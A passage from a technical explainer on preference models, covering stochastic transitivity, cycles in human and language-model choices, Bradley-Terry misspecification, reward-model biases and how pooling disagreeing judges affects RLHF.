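B and C tie, so the strong form would require A to beat C at least 84% of the time. A beats C less often than that, so the strong form fails even though A has the highest utility and wins both of its comparisons.

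The moderate form does hold for Gaussian noise, including correlated noise. The standard deviation $\sigma_{ij}$ of the difference between two items behaves like a distance, so $\sigma_{ik} \le \sigma_{ij} + \sigma_{jk}$. If $u_i \ge u_j \ge u_k$, then

$$\frac{u_i - u_k}{\sigma_{ik}} \ge \frac{(u_i - u_j) + (u_j - u_k)}{\sigma_{ij} + \sigma_{jk}} \ge \min\left\{\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sigma_{ij}},\, \frac{u_j - u_k}{\sigma_{jk}}\right\}$$

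The last step holds because the middle fraction lies between the two on the right. Applying $\Phi$ to both ends gives the moderate form. Conversely, He and Natenzon prove that, apart from some borderline cases, any choice probabilities that satisfy the moderate form fit a model in which choice depends on a utility difference divided by a distance. The choices among the pony and the two bicycles satisfy the moderate form but not the strong one.

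Gaussian noise with fixed means also rules out majority cycles, because $i$ beats $j$ more than half the time exactly when $u_i > u_j$. But a Gaussian model can fail to fit even when there is no cycle. If the percentages in the A-B-C table were the true probabilities, no model with jointly Gaussian values and fixed means could produce them, because they violate the moderate form of transitivity.

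### How random utilities can produce a cycle

Other random utility models can break even the weak form. Take three dice, each with three numbers that appear on two faces apiece:

| Die | Numbers |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

If dice A, B and C are compared in pairs and the higher roll wins, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Each die is an item whose value varies independently around a mean of 5, so this is a random utility model. The cycle arises because the three distributions have different shapes. The cycle cannot be very strong, because with three independent values at least one of the three majorities must be 62% or less.

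In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around this effect, which they call the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. They found that a cycle could be participants' most common pattern of choices, even after considering transitive but noisy preferences as an explanation.

Correlated values can produce a larger cycle. In an example from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

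The same thing can happen within one person. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a hypothetical professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she is teaching. She teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, each day in a different building, so the order of the three places by distance changes with the day. Her choices over the term form a two-thirds majority cycle, even though she has a single, transitive ordering on any given day.

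Such a mixture of orderings cannot produce every set of choice probabilities. Suppose that another professor chooses A over B 90% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. Whenever her ordering puts C above A, it must also put B above A or C above B, and each of those happens only 10% of the time. She can therefore choose C over A at most 20% of the time. In general,

$$p(i, j) + p(j, k) - p(i, k) \le 1$$

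This is the triangle inequality for choice probabilities, and every random utility model satisfies it. If the second professor chose A over C only 70% of the time, her choices would satisfy the weak form, but no mixture of orderings could explain them. The A-B-C table violates the moderate form, but its sum is only 0.9, and a mixture reproduces it exactly: 50% of choices follow the order ABC, 10% ACB, 20% BCA and 20% CAB.

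| Model | Guarantees weak form | Guarantees moderate form | Guarantees strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, or probit Case V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian noise with unequal variances or correlations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent noise with a different shape for each item | No | No | No |
| Mixture of orderings | No | No | No |

### Do people choose in cycles?

The best-known evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which Tversky looked for a decision rule that should produce cycles. Suppose an employer choosing between two applicants hires the one with the higher IQ, but ignores differences of 3 points or less and hires the more experienced applicant instead. Applicants X, Y and Z have IQs of 110, 113 and 116, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience, respectively. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z because of experience, but Z over X because of IQ.

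Tversky built five gambles to trigger this rule. They ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning \$4.00. Participants saw the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as shaded parts of a disc, so the difference in chances between neighbouring gambles was hard to see. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of the expected pattern, and had them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks.

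Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was significant for five of them by Tversky's tests. The first participant chose the higher payoff between 75% and 85% of the time in each of the four neighbouring pairs, but chose the \$5.00 gamble over the \$4.00 one only 15% of the time. Another participant described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards. When asked whether the rule might make his choices intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

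Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person whose ordering changes from day to day can violate the weak form without ever having intransitive preferences. They also cite a 1985 paper in which Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that Tversky had used the wrong distribution for his test statistic. With the correct distribution, only one participant's violation was significant. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities instead, they also found one significant violation among the eight participants.

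They then ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles. Only two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation, both from the same student, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. The test detected 77% of the violations in simulated data, so it was not especially weak. These results support transitive preferences at each moment but not one fixed utility per gamble. The triangle inequalities allow the ordering to change with every choice, so data can satisfy them and still be impossible under either standard model.

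Birnbaum's reply, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak but argues that choice percentages cannot show whether preferences are transitive. Suppose someone compares A, B and C in 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they make the three opposite choices. Their percentages satisfy the triangle inequality even though their choices form a cycle in every round.

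Birnbaum recommends recording the whole pattern of choices in each round and asking each question twice per round to measure errors. If someone's true preference stays the same within a round and they answer wrongly with probability $e$, their two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. A reversal rate of 32% therefore implies an error rate of 20%. Researchers can then use the error rates to estimate how many observed cycles are mistakes. Tversky's data do not survive in a form that allows this analysis.

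Later studies disagree about how common cycles are. *Risky decision making* cites several attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment, which did not find his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and report that many individuals violated the weak form of transitivity in the way a model of Tversky's type predicts. Outside gambling, *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* found that the moral choices of all 28 participants were compatible with a single transitive preference plus noise, but the fit was poor when the researchers allowed only low error rates. Cycles evidently can occur when the options are designed to encourage them, but these studies do not show that cycles are common in ordinary choices.

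### Testing the standard models on chatbot votes

The triangle inequalities test whether any mixture of orderings could explain the choices. Makur and Singh test the narrower claim that a particular link function and one utility per item generated the data. They fit the utilities to half of the comparisons, then measure how far the predictions are from the other half.

For a pair with $k$ comparisons in the second half, let $Z$ be the number of wins for the first item and $\hat{F}$ its predicted probability of winning. The obvious measure of error is $(Z/k - \hat{F})^2$, but sampling noise makes this positive on average even if the prediction is perfect. Makur and Singh correct for the noise, and their statistic adds up the following over all pairs:

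$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{k(k-1)} - 2\hat{F}\,\frac{Z}{k} + \hat{F}^2$$

The first term averages $p^2$, where $p$ is the true probability, so the whole expression averages $(p - \hat{F})^2$. For example, if the model predicts 70% and the item wins 7 of 10 comparisons, the result is −0.02, which offsets the positive values from other samples. The total is too large if it exceeds 95% of the totals from many datasets simulated from the model.

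They applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, starting with the five chatbots that appeared most often and adding two at a time. For each group, they repeated the random split of the data to see how much the statistic varied. Both the Bradley-Terry and equal-variance probit models fitted adequately for groups of about nine, with roughly 10% of the statistics above the threshold. With 21 chatbots, about 60% were above it.

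The misfit could have causes other than cyclic preferences among voters. The link function could have the wrong shape. The data also recorded which response came first, so a habit of favouring the first response would worsen the fit of both models, which ignore order. The test can detect smaller average errors as the number of chatbots grows, so some of the increase may come from the test's greater sensitivity rather than a worse fit.

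### Cycles in language models' choices

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the strong form without assuming a particular link function. Seven open-weight language models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, each did four tasks of 50 items. They compared US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they were, and people by which one a runaway car should hit. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions.

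The researchers first ranked the items by their average win rate. For each set of three items, they then measured how far the top item's probability of being chosen over the bottom one fell below the minimum the strong form requires. In the A-B-C table, A beat C 60% of the time instead of the required 80%, so the shortfall is 0.2. They averaged the shortfalls and compared the result with 1,000 simulated data sets in which an item's chance of winning increased with its lead in average win rate.

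In nearly every case, the actual shortfall was larger than the simulations predicted. GPT-OSS 20B's choices, for example, included a cycle in which it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Wording and order do not explain the result, because the shortfall was still larger than expected when Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order.

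The violations varied greatly in size. In the tests with fixed wording and order, the typical excess shortfall was 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With so many comparisons, a violation can be statistically significant and still make no practical difference. The simulations also use average win rates to approximate utilities. The paper justifies this approximation for items with similar utilities, but it may be less accurate for cities, which can differ greatly in size.

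Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices because, they say, all random utility models satisfy the strong form. That premise is true only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. A Gaussian model with unequal variances can break the strong form with a single utility per item, as the example with means of 1, 0 and 0 showed. The test therefore doesn't rule out such models, including the one that Mantas Mazeika and co-authors fitted to language models' choices. Strong majority cycles, like the one involving the athlete, would rule them out, but the average shortfall doesn't distinguish cycles from milder violations.

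### One ordering or several?

As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several orderings. In their mixture model, each comparison draws one of up to five sets of Bradley-Terry utilities, with set $h$ having probability $\pi_h$. With probability $\alpha_h$ the choice is a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the utilities in that set:

$$p(i, j) = \sum_h \pi_h \left[\frac{\alpha_h}{2} + (1 - \alpha_h)\,\sigma\big(u_i^{(h)} - u_j^{(h)}\big)\right]$$

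The table shows the effective number of orderings, which accounts for how often the model uses each one. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a 90-10 split counts as about 1.4.

| Language model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
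| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Eight of the 28 fits needed only one ordering, and a ninth needed barely more than one, so a mixture of orderings cannot fully explain the violations. For example, OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excess shortfalls on half-lives, but its fit there needed only one ordering. Unequal noise is one possible reason for the shortfall.

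The evidence for several orderings is better elsewhere. Chawla and colleagues fitted the models to four fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and car dilemmas. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four orderings but did less well with five, so the values near 5 in the table are uncertain. Four of the fits also had numerical problems.

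An additional ordering does not necessarily represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. The question has a correct answer, so this looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same data as a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate orderings exist inside the models.

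### Preference models without a utility

If choices really form cycles, the most direct solution is to estimate the choice probability for each pair separately. This takes 1,225 numbers for 50 items, compared with 49 for the Bradley-Terry model, and this approach can't predict a pair from other comparisons. Fang and colleagues describe methods that restore some of this ability by assuming a simpler structure in the table of probabilities, without requiring a single ordering.

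One such structure gives each item two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and sets the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ to $a_i b_j - b_i a_j$. If every $b_i$ is 1, this reduces to $a_i - a_j$, the Bradley-Terry model. If the pairs are instead the coordinates of three evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, each item beats the next with a probability of 70%, and the third beats the first with the same probability. For chatbot responses, a neural network can compute each response's two numbers from its text, or it can take both responses as input and output a choice probability directly.

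Without a utility, there is no score for a language model to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, instead seeks the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ mentioned earlier, which no other policy $\pi$ beats more than half the time:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*,\; y' \sim \pi}\,[\,p(y, y')\,] \ge \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

If one response beats every other more than half the time, the best policy always gives that response. If the preferences form a cycle, the best policy has to vary its answer. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Any fixed answer would then lose to one of the others more than half the time. The best policy gives A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half, and each of the three wins half the time against this mixture.

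C is the most common answer in this policy, but it would win only 45% of its comparisons if each response faced its two opponents equally often, compared with 60% for A. If each response had a single utility, the best response overall would also be the hardest to beat, but in a cycle these can be different responses. Developers then have to decide which they want, because the preference data don't determine that choice.

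Giving up utilities also has practical drawbacks. A reward model can find the best of 100 responses by scoring each one, whereas a model that only compares pairs may need 4,950 comparisons and may find no overall winner. The best policy also depends on which responses are available. If B were removed from the example, the policy would always choose C, because C beats A.

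## What the fit returns when the model is wrong or the judges disagree

No Bradley-Terry model matches the shares in the A-B-C table, yet Zermelo's algorithm still returned a utility for each item. Maximum likelihood finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, and which model is closest depends on how often judges compared each pair. When judges disagree, a single set of utilities also has to represent people who want different things.

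### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Suppose judges choose $i$ over $j$ with true probability $p$, and the model predicts $q$. The average loss per comparison splits into two parts:

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = \underbrace{-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)}_{\text{the same for every model}} + \underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{KL divergence of } p \text{ from } q}$$

Only the KL divergence depends on the model. Given plenty of data, maximum likelihood therefore picks the utilities that minimise

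$$\sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(i,j)\,\|\,q(i,j)\big)$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the number of times the pair met. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the same result for reward models.

If some set of utilities reproduces every choice probability, the sum can reach zero and the weights $m_{ij}$ don't matter. Otherwise the fit gives up accuracy on rarely compared pairs to gain it on common ones. To see the effect, treat the A-B-C table's shares of 80%, 70% and 60% as the true probabilities and change only the number of comparisons:

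| A-B, B-C and A-C comparisons | $u_A$ | $u_B$ | $u_C$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.57 | −0.14 | −0.43 | A, B, C |
| 10, 100, 100 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.41 | B, A, C |
| 100, 10, 100 | 0.58 | −0.60 | 0.02 | A, C, B |
| 100, 100, 10 | 1.06 | −0.17 | −0.89 | A, B, C |

When A and B rarely meet, the fit ranks them mostly by their results against C, where B does better. It therefore puts B first and gives A a 46% chance of beating B, although A really wins 80% of the time. The loss is low despite this error. The average KL divergence is 0.014, compared with 0.039 when all pairs meet equally often, because the badly predicted pair makes up only a twentieth of the data.

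Analysts can check for this dependence by giving some pairs more weight, refitting the model and seeing whether the utilities move by more than sampling error would explain. If they do, the model is wrong in a way that matters for the ranking.

More data does not correct for a wrong model. Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on simulated choices that followed a Bradley-Terry model, and on choices altered so that no Bradley-Terry model fit them exactly but the closest-fitting model stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to their target in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry choices and 6.6 points for the altered ones.

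### Equal counts rank items by total wins

If every pair meets $m$ times, the condition that predicted wins equal actual wins becomes

$$w_i = m\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

If $u_i > u_k$, the model gives $i$ a better chance than $k$ against every other opponent, and a better than even chance against $k$. Item $i$ therefore has more predicted wins than $k$, and so more actual wins. The fit ranks the items by total wins, which are 14, 9 and 7 in the A-B-C table.

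Ranking by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the equivalence assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and utilities that can take any value. The equivalence relies on the logistic link, because a probit fit does not generally reproduce win totals.

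The Borda count can fail to rank first an option that a majority prefers to every alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red gets seven pairwise votes in total and blue gets six, so the fit ranks red first. Blue would win without green, but adding green helps red because all five people prefer red to green.

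Everybody ranks red first or second, so the result isn't absurd. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency to favour broadly acceptable options may partly explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average". That is a conjecture, and safety training could also make them feel that way.

### When data admit a Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues also ask what kind of data a Bradley-Terry model can represent exactly. Imagine a data set in which, for each prompt, one process supplies the winning response and another supplies the losing response, independently of each other. Let $p_+(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ turns up as the winner and $p_-(y)$ the probability that it turns up as the loser. The odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are then

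$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = \frac{s(y)}{s(y')}, \qquad s(y) = \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the log-ratio $\log\,[p_+(y)/p_-(y)]$ as the utility. A response that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1, while one that makes up 1% of winners and 2% of losers scores about −0.7.

Independence between winners and losers is sufficient for a Bradley-Terry model to fit, but not necessary. If judges always compare the same two responses and pick A 80% of the time, the winner determines the loser, so the two are not independent. A Bradley-Terry model still fits perfectly, with odds of 4 to 1. But the log-ratio interpretation fails, because A makes up 80% of winners and 20% of losers, and B the reverse, so the formula would give odds of 16 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove a weaker converse, that any Bradley-Terry choice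 probabilities match those of some data set with independent winners and losers, though not necessarily the one being fitted.

When developers take every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model, the winners and losers are independent. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is to write a response than the weak model is. It tracks quality only to the extent that the source does, and a stylistic habit of the strong model will also earn a high score. Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry may be misspecified when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Such dependence is a reason to check the fit, but it doesn't prove that Bradley-Terry is wrong, as the two-response case shows.

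### Margin and connectivity

A reward model orders two responses correctly if its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. The size of the error depends on connectivity, which is the smallest possible ratio of how much two reward functions differ on the training comparisons to how much they differ on the test responses. If connectivity is near zero, two functions can agree on almost all the training data and still rank new responses differently. When each item has its own utility, connectivity reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is.

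They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets and tested them all on prompts from UltraFeedback, with another reward model supplying the correct answers:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

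HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF may have low connectivity and accuracy because many of their comparisons are about safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP did better despite its small margins. But four data sets are too few to separate the two factors, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt.

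### What a larger network cannot fix

A reward model can fit badly because the network is too small or because no scores would fit. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate these causes with a quantity they call triangle-curl. It takes three responses and adds up the true log-odds around the triangle. By Good's rule, the sum is zero under a Bradley-Terry model. In the A-B-C table it is

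$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} + \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} + \log\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 1.39 + 0.85 - 0.41 = 1.83$$

Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples. Wills and colleagues give an upper bound on the excess loss, which is the loss above that of an unrestricted predictor. The bound has one term for the network's limited capacity and another for triangle-curl. A larger network can make the capacity term arbitrarily small but does not change the curl term. If the log-odds and scores are bounded, the excess loss is also at least a constant multiple of triangle-curl.

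They then use a standard inequality to show that the share of choices a model predicts correctly falls short of the best possible share by at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$. In the design that ranked B first, this allows a shortfall of up to 17 percentage points. The real shortfall is 3 points, since the model gets only the rare A-B pair wrong. The guarantee is loose here, and since it covers an average over all pairs, we can infer little from it about any particular pair.

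Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing a network with the best network of its kind. Suppose networks of a certain kind can never score two near-synonymous answers more than 0.01 apart, and judges always prefer the same one. The lowest loss such a network can achieve on this pair is 0.688. A network that scores the wrong answer very slightly higher has a loss of 0.693, so it is nearly optimal for its kind even though it always orders the pair incorrectly. This doesn't contradict Wills and colleagues, who measure loss against an unrestricted predictor that could reach zero loss on this pair. Mohri and Zhong recommend requiring a minimum score gap that grows with the difference in meaning between the answers. Their counterexample concerns pairs that the network can barely tell apart, where a wrong order often does little harm.

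### Position, length and other systematic errors

A judge who favours the answer on the left has the same bias in every comparison, so collecting more judgments makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Randomising the order keeps the bias from favouring particular items, but the fit still underestimates the differences between them. Suppose A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and being on the left adds 2 to an answer's log-odds. A then wins 95% of the time on the left and 27% on the right, or 61% overall. A fit that ignores position estimates A's lead as 0.45 instead of 1. Adding a position term to the regression recovers the correct lead.

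Position bias is relatively easy to correct because position belongs to the comparison, not the answer. If the order is random, position is also unrelated to quality, so removing its effect cannot remove a real preference. If the order is fixed, the effects of position and quality are harder to separate. On MT-Bench, Katoch and colleagues found that claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b mostly appeared first. They estimate that appearing second gives an advantage of 0.165 in log-odds. The printed confidence interval includes zero, but it is lopsided around the estimate in a way that suggests a misprinted sign, so the effect may be more certain than it looks.

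Length is a property of the answer itself, so adjusting for it can also remove deserved credit, as noted earlier. Suppose every extra 100 words raises an answer's log-odds by 0.3, of which 0.2 reflects useful content and 0.1 is bias towards long answers. Model X writes 200 more words than model Y, and the two are otherwise equal:

| Adjustment | X's lead | X's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 65% |
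| Remove only the bias | 0.4 | 60% |
| Remove the whole effect of length | 0 | 50% |

Regression estimates only the total of 0.3, so a standard length adjustment gives the last row. An experiment can separate the bias from the useful content. If researchers pad answers with words that add nothing and judges still prefer the longer version, that preference is bias by most standards. The right adjustment also depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know which model people choose should not adjust for length.

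### Judging clips by regret

Sometimes the logistic link is adequate but the utility measures the wrong quantity. The early robot experiments scored a video clip by adding up the rewards at each moment, a sum called the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes a model in which people instead choose the clip with less regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

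Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a door. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. But walking away wastes two steps and adds two more to get back, so that clip has a regret of 4, while the other has a regret of 0. With a logistic link, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the clip where the robot walks towards the door.

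Knox and co-authors found that regret described human choices better than partial return and produced reward functions closer to what people wanted. They left tests with deep learning to future work. Regret is also harder to use, because calculating it requires knowing the best behaviour under a reward function that the system is still learning. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach, changing how people choose so that their choices match the model.

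The distinction matters less for a chatbot's answer to a single question. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two models agree if both clips start in the same state, have predictable transitions and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. In a longer conversation, an answer can leave the user in a better or worse position for the next step, so the two models can disagree again.

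### Pooling judges who disagree

Suppose every judge follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly, but with different utilities. For three quarters of them, A, B and C are worth 4, 2 and 0. For the rest, they are worth 0, 2 and 4. When their choices are pooled, the judges choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69% and A over C 74%. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the first two figures would imply 83% for A over C. The average of several logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve, so the pooled choices fit no Bradley-Terry model even though each judge's choices do.

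Pooling can also reverse the verdict on a single pair. Suppose 90% of people gain 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B, and 10% lose 10. The average change is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1$, so average utility favours B. The share of choices that go to A is

$$0.9\,\sigma(1) + 0.1\,\sigma(-10) = 0.658$$

and the pooled fit gives A a lead of $\log(0.658/0.342)$, or about 0.65.

Because the logistic curve flattens out, a judge who stands to lose a great deal affects the fit little more than one who stands to lose a moderate amount. If the minority lost only 3, the average would favour A by 0.6, but the fitted lead would rise only from 0.65 to 0.68. Averaging assumes that we can add different people's utilities, which, as discussed earlier, choices alone do not justify. Even if we accept a common unit, we cannot rely on the pooled fit to find the average.

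Siththaranjan and colleagues call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is or which instructions they received. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. Those users would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns to favour answers that leave the grants out, which greatly harms the students who need them.

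Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled fit ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for every option. That condition fails for Pell Grants, where opinions vary far more than they do about most advice. No other method can always rank options by average utility either, because populations with different averages can make identical choices. They add that ignoring extreme utilities is not always bad, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. The Borda count also gives annotators who want to influence the result a reason to misreport their preferences.

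### Which voting rules does the fit obey?

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by the conditions it satisfies. One condition, Pareto optimality, requires the rule to rank A above B if every voter prefers A to B. Another, pairwise majority consistency, requires the final ranking to match the majority's choice on every pair whenever such a ranking exists.

With equal counts and a free utility for each response, a Bradley-Terry fit satisfies the Pareto condition but not the majority condition, as the colours example showed. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the fit can violate both conditions when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights apply to every pair, so the fit may reverse a unanimous preference in order to match other pairs better. The result covers every loss of the usual convex type, so switching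 to a probit link would not help. The paper also gives a rule that satisfies both conditions, but it requires complete rankings and fixed features, whereas large reward models usually learn their features.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply that the majority condition does hold in practice. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt, so no pair has conflicting labels. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat. A response that beats all the others comes first, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it. The fit does not guarantee Pareto optimality, or that it will pick an option that most voters rank first.

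The reply is weaker than it seems, because when each pair has only one label, that label may not match the majority's preference. Suppose a randomly chosen person from the group of five labels each pair of colours. Red always beats green and beats blue with probability 0.4, so it beats both 40% of the time. Most of the group prefers blue to each of the other colours, but blue has to win two separate labels, each with probability 0.6, so it beats both only 36% of the time. The rest of the time, the labels form a cycle. A network trained on many similar prompts also averages over such labels, which brings back the Borda count.

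Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with the majority's choice before fitting. That would put blue first, but it would also make A's victory in the 90-10 example complete, because majority voting ignores how much people care.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. In their model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses option $i$ over option $j$ with Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(\beta(u_i - u_j))$, where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices.

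Some loss is unavoidable when a method sees only one comparison per user. Suppose $\beta = 5$, and 10% of users value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 90% value it at 0 and every other response at 0.044. Every pair of responses then splits evenly, so no such method can find the special response, even though its average utility is 0.1, about 2.5 times that of any other.

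For large $\beta$, this unavoidable distortion is about $\beta/2$, which Nash learning, described earlier, achieves. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially when a KL penalty keeps the policy near the original model. The exponential case works like the table row that put B above A. Users compare two responses mainly with a popular third one, so the fit ranks the two in the wrong order. The original model rarely produces the popular response, so the KL penalty leaves the policy to choose between the two misranked ones.

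These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how often similar cases occur. They also leave open whether RLHF does as badly when the compared responses come from the model that training starts from, as is common. A method with the best worst-case guarantee can still choose badly. In the 90-10 example, Nash learning also picks A, because A wins 66% of comparisons.

Their argument also applies to Chatbot Arena, where voters have different tasks and tastes. If one set of utilities cannot represent the votes, the site's uneven sampling of models can change the ranking as well as its precision.

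### What binary choices hide about the judges

The three-quarters majority and its opposing minority produced pooled shares of 69%, 69% and 74%. The shares would be exactly the same if half the population valued A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0 and the other half were indifferent and chose at random. A policy of always giving A would harm a quarter of the people in the divided population but nobody in the half-indifferent one.

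If each judge answers only one question, we cannot distinguish these populations, however much data we collect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result: minimising an average loss over such choices cannot in general recover how much the utility gap varies between people. Here the gap between A and B has a variance of 3 in the divided population and 1 in the half-indifferent one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) credits Chidambaram and co-authors with a general analysis of what binary and richer answers can identify. According to Raheja and Pochhi's summary, the analysis concludes that rankings of three or more responses are needed.

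Linking several answers from the same judge also helps distinguish the two populations. If each judge compares A with B and B with C, about 20% of the divided population will choose B over A and C over B, compared with 13% of the half-indifferent population. To link the answers, developers need only record an anonymous identifier for each judge.

### Mixtures, separate utilities and distributions over scores

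A mixture model assumes a few types of judge, each with its own utilities, and estimates those utilities along with each type's share of the population. It can represent the divided population if the data show which answers came from the same judge. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, which instead averages over a range of sensitivities to the same underlying preference. If none of the sensitivities is negative, MixDPO can fit the pooled shares perfectly by treating half the judges as indifferent, even when a quarter of them prefer the opposite.

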